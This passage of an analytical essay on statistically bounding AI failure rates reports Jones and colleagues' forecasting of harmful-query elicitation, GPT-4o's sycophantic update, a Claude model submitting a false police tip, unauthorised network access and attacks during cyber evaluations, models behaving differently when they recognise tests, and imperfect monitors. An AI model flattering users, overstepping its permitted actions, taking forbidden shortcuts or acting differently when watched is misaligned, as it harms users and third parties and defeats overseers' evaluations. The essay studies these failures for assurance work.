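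In an invented example, the riskiest 1% of 1,000 test queries have elicitation probabilities above 10^-6, and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above 10^-4. The size of the exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, so each further tenfold step multiplies it by two-thirds.

| Number of queries, n | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
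| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

An ordinary test with one answer per query would almost certainly have found nothing wrong.

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries seeking instructions for making each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

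Some errors were large, and the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell-shaped curve to all the test queries.

Most of these forecasts estimated the chance that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. They correctly forecast in 75% of cases whether at least one query would produce such an answer more than half the time.

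They also tested whether different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions in multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A model's answers to such questions may not show how it would act in an open-ended task.

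An assessor could use this track record to set θ, the prior confidence that a system meets its goal. If 86% of forecasts are within a factor of ten of the true value, the assessor should have at least 86% confidence that the true value is no more than ten times the forecast. But this holds only if the new model and kind of harm resemble those in the study, and it concerns the worst query rather than the average failure probability.

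The method replaces operating time with the assumptions that the trend among the riskiest queries continues far beyond the test and that the test queries come from the same distribution as queries in real use. Jones and colleagues checked the first assumption over at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, which they expect to need only slightly more extrapolation.

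That seems optimistic for failures with an unusual trigger. Suppose one query in ten million contains a phrase that always makes the model fail. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the phrase, and its existence can't be inferred from the riskiest of the other queries. A billion uses would still produce about a hundred failures. Jones and colleagues didn't test the second assumption, and they note that attackers adapt their queries and that users put models to new uses.

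### Deciding what counts as a failure

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows what can happen when the definition of failure omits sycophancy. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

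The update's results on standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's release checks measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive response from users.

A larger trial of the same kind wouldn't have helped. The flattery was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it within two days of the full release, so a few hundred well-chosen conversations would probably have revealed it beforehand. OpenAI had started to reward the model in training for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and the trial used the same marks as one of its measures of success. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery could do well in both, so the trial could pass a model because of the fault it should have caught.

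Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes an incident in Anthropic's own testing. On 18 July 2026, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model used the form to submit an invented sighting. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody followed it up.

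Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The company acknowledged that these instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) still lists the false tip among things Claude should not have done. A log that counted only violations of the written rules might have recorded that run as failure-free.

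Assessors can define some failures in advance, such as a model giving working instructions for a listed chemical weapon. "Unintended action" is much harder to define, because an agent with web access can do harm in ways that nobody thought to list.

### A profile that users keep changing

The queries people send to a model also change. In 2025 OpenAI noticed that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier and had not been a main focus of its safety work. Reweighting the old record can't correct for an entirely new kind of query.

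More capable models encourage new uses. If a model can't operate a web browser, its record contains no tasks in which it could send a false tip to the police. Once its successor can use a browser, even billions of safe conversations provide no upper bound on how often the successor will misuse a web form.

In Anthropic's figures, the rate of more serious incidents depends heavily on the setting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of model sessions) in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no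 others as severe, a rate of one in 120 million.

These rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500, and neither can be used to predict what will happen in another setting. All four incidents happened in evaluations built by one partner company. Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. Because the incidents share this cause, they also can't be counted as four independent failures.

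The average failure probability applies to someone who sends typical queries, but an attacker can search for the worst query and send it repeatedly. In the invented example, one query in 100,000 has an elicitation probability of at least 1.7%, so an attacker who finds one and sends it 180 times has about a 95% chance of success. If the attacker then publishes the query, thousands of people may use it on the same day.

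In one respect, language models fit the standard statistical formulas better than flight control software does. Each new conversation normally starts from the same internal state, which is one of Miller's conditions for treating runs as independent. Memory features weaken this advantage because they carry information from one conversation to the next. For example, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases.

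### Failures that come to light months later

Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the model submitted it, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". One of the four cybersecurity incidents, which happened in January 2026, took even longer to find. Anthropic's first search missed the relevant transcripts, and the company found them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

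Delays like these shorten the usable record. If failures can take 81 days to come to light, an assessor can't yet count the most recent 81 days as failure-free. When a developer replaces a model after 90 days, the assessor can count only its first nine days. At a billion queries a day, that leaves 9 billion queries instead of 90 billion, which makes the bound ten times weaker.

Because failures can be discovered late, the developer of a system that changes every ten weeks may train and release the next version before learning that the current one has failed. An assessor who uses the old version's record to support the new one should therefore wait for late reports, or at least leave out the period in which failures could still be undiscovered.

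Some failures may go undetected. Nobody can read 481 million transcripts, so Anthropic scanned them for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. However, a Claude model that reviews another may misjudge the same cases. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

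AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, measured how many cases its monitor misses by running it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand. It treats its counts of attempted cheating as lower bounds. An assessor can use such a check to correct for missed failures only if the failures people find by hand resemble the rest.

### Models that recognise a test

An evaluation is also weaker evidence about real use if the model can tell the two apart. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated,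 according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

In the worst case, the model behaves well whenever it considers the possibility that it is being tested. Only 4% of the runs would then provide evidence about its behaviour in real use, so 10,000 clean runs would count as 400. The 95% bound would rise 25-fold, from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 400. This is an extreme assumption, because a model that considers the possibility can still decide that it isn't being tested, or act the same way regardless.

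Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment using a programming task that tempts models to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions included a sentence saying that the task was a test of its behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the previous version's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%.

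Anthropic's audit found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company said little about whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found an effect in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted its results substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong.

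If models generally behave worse in tests, a clean evaluation is stronger evidence than it appears. But even two successive versions of Fable reacted differently, so an assessor would have to measure the size of the effect again after each update. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment and monitoring of real internal use alongside fixed evaluations. Real use gives a model fewer cues that it is being tested, so monitoring can show whether the evaluations were misleading.

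### Grounds for believing that a new model is no worse

To give the old model's record any weight, an assessor needs a value for φ, the confidence that the new version fails no more often than the old one. Developers rarely publish the data needed to estimate it. OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o allow a very rough estimate. If the April version was one of the five and the other four did no harm, the flat-prior formula gives a 5/7 (71%) chance that the next update does no harm. Even this may be too high, because an update that OpenAI kept could still have made some rare failures more common.

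If φ were 71%, the old record would help little, because in the earlier two-version example it helped only if φ was higher than θ.

Testing the parts of an update separately may not justify a high φ either. OpenAI found that each change in the April update looked beneficial on its own. Its early assessment was that the changes together caused the sycophancy by weakening the main training signal, which had kept it in check. An assessor who was 99% sure of each change and multiplied the figures would have missed this combined effect.

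A more capable model can also be worse in a particular respect. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) compares three OpenAI models in simulated cybersecurity evaluations. GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity, so the result concerns what the model attempts, and a user of the complete product might see much less of it. Still, an assessor can't assume that φ is high just because a model is newer or better at most tasks, and should use a separate φ for each kind of harm.

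For small changes to conventional software, comparing the outputs of the old and new versions can replace φ. This comparison is harder for AI models, because retrained language models seldom word their answers identically. A person or another AI model has to judge whether each new answer is as safe as the old one, so the comparison again depends on a checker.

Outside assessors also need to know when a model has changed. OpenAI didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle, and it didn't describe the changes in enough detail in its release notes. Someone recording GPT-4o's behaviour could have combined results from two versions without realising it. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates.

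### Rules that let a new version rely on an old one

Some regulators already allow developers to use the assessment of one AI system to support the assessment of another. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic risks" from the most advanced models, such as helping people to make biological weapons. The chapter has a lighter procedure for "similarly safe or safer models".

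A developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test a new model for a given risk if the model meets three conditions when compared with a reference model whose risk the developer has already judged acceptable. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. There must also be no known change, in areas such as the model's abilities, tendencies or safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk.

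This is a no-worse-than claim made separately for each kind of harm, which is sensible. But under the code the claim is either accepted or not, while the conservative Bayesian method uses the probability that it is true. The code also compares mainly what the models can do. That works for weapons knowledge, since a model with no more of it than its predecessor can hardly teach more, but less well for sycophancy or unauthorised attacks, where a model with the same abilities may use them differently. The most important releases are usually more capable than any earlier model, so many of them won't qualify.

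Under a 2022 law, the manufacturer of a medical device that contains AI can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application for the device. The plan describes the intended changes, such as retraining on images from new scanners, and assesses their risks. It also sets out how the manufacturer will test each change and what results the new version must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

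Here the evidence for "no worse" comes from a test that the regulator approved before anybody knew the result, so the manufacturer could not choose a favourable test afterwards. The approach suits devices whose errors are common enough to measure. If a retrained program detects 950 of 1,000 tumours, its true detection rate is at least about 93.7%, with 95% confidence. If a catastrophic error is rare, 1,000 tests without one would show only that it occurs less than 3 times in 1,000.

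If another manufacturer claims that its product is substantially equivalent to such a device, the law also requires it to use the version that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. Small losses from successive updates therefore can't lower the standard for later products. A developer of language models could adopt the same rule by always comparing new versions with one fully assessed model instead of with their immediate predecessors.

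An FDA plan depends on a narrow intended use, which general-purpose models lack. Neither the plan nor the EU code uses a calculation to combine the old record with new results. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find the same gap in older rules such as substantial equivalence.

### Trusting the model or trusting its guards

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who helped to develop the conservative methods for nuclear and aviation software, argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that engineers need to understand almost completely any component on which safety depends. They argue that nobody can understand AI built by machine learning this well, so they would trust the model as little as possible and surround it with simpler "guards" that engineers can verify by conventional means.

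The burden of proof could move from the model to something that changes less often, such as a network block that stops a model under test from reaching the internet. Suppose the model tries to attack an outside system in one task in 10,000, and an assessor is 99% sure the block has no relevant flaw. By Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel argument, the chance of a successful attack is at most 10^-4 × 10^-2, or one in a million per task, plus an allowance for mistakes that affect both estimates. When the developer retrains the model, the block and the evidence about its design stay the same.

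Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents support the case for such guards. The models were supposed to have no internet access, and a correctly configured block would have prevented all four. The incidents also show that a simple guard can be missing or misconfigured for months without anyone noticing, so 99% confidence requires regular checks as well as a good design.

Guards of this kind work better for actions than for words, because a short program can block a network connection but can't recognise flattery or bad medical advice. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge a similar problem for vehicles, where a guard often needs machine learning to perceive its surroundings, and accept that engineers will have to place some trust in AI components. If the guard is a language model, the developer may replace it as often as the model it monitors, and both may have learned the same mistakes.

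When a model is replaced, part of a guard's failure-free record stops counting as evidence, even if the guard is simple and never changes. The network block will have stopped only the kinds of attack that earlier models could attempt. If a new model is much better at finding flaws in software, the block's operational profile changes. The developer would then need to test the block against the new model's attacks, in an isolated copy of the system, before using the old record as evidence of the block's reliability.
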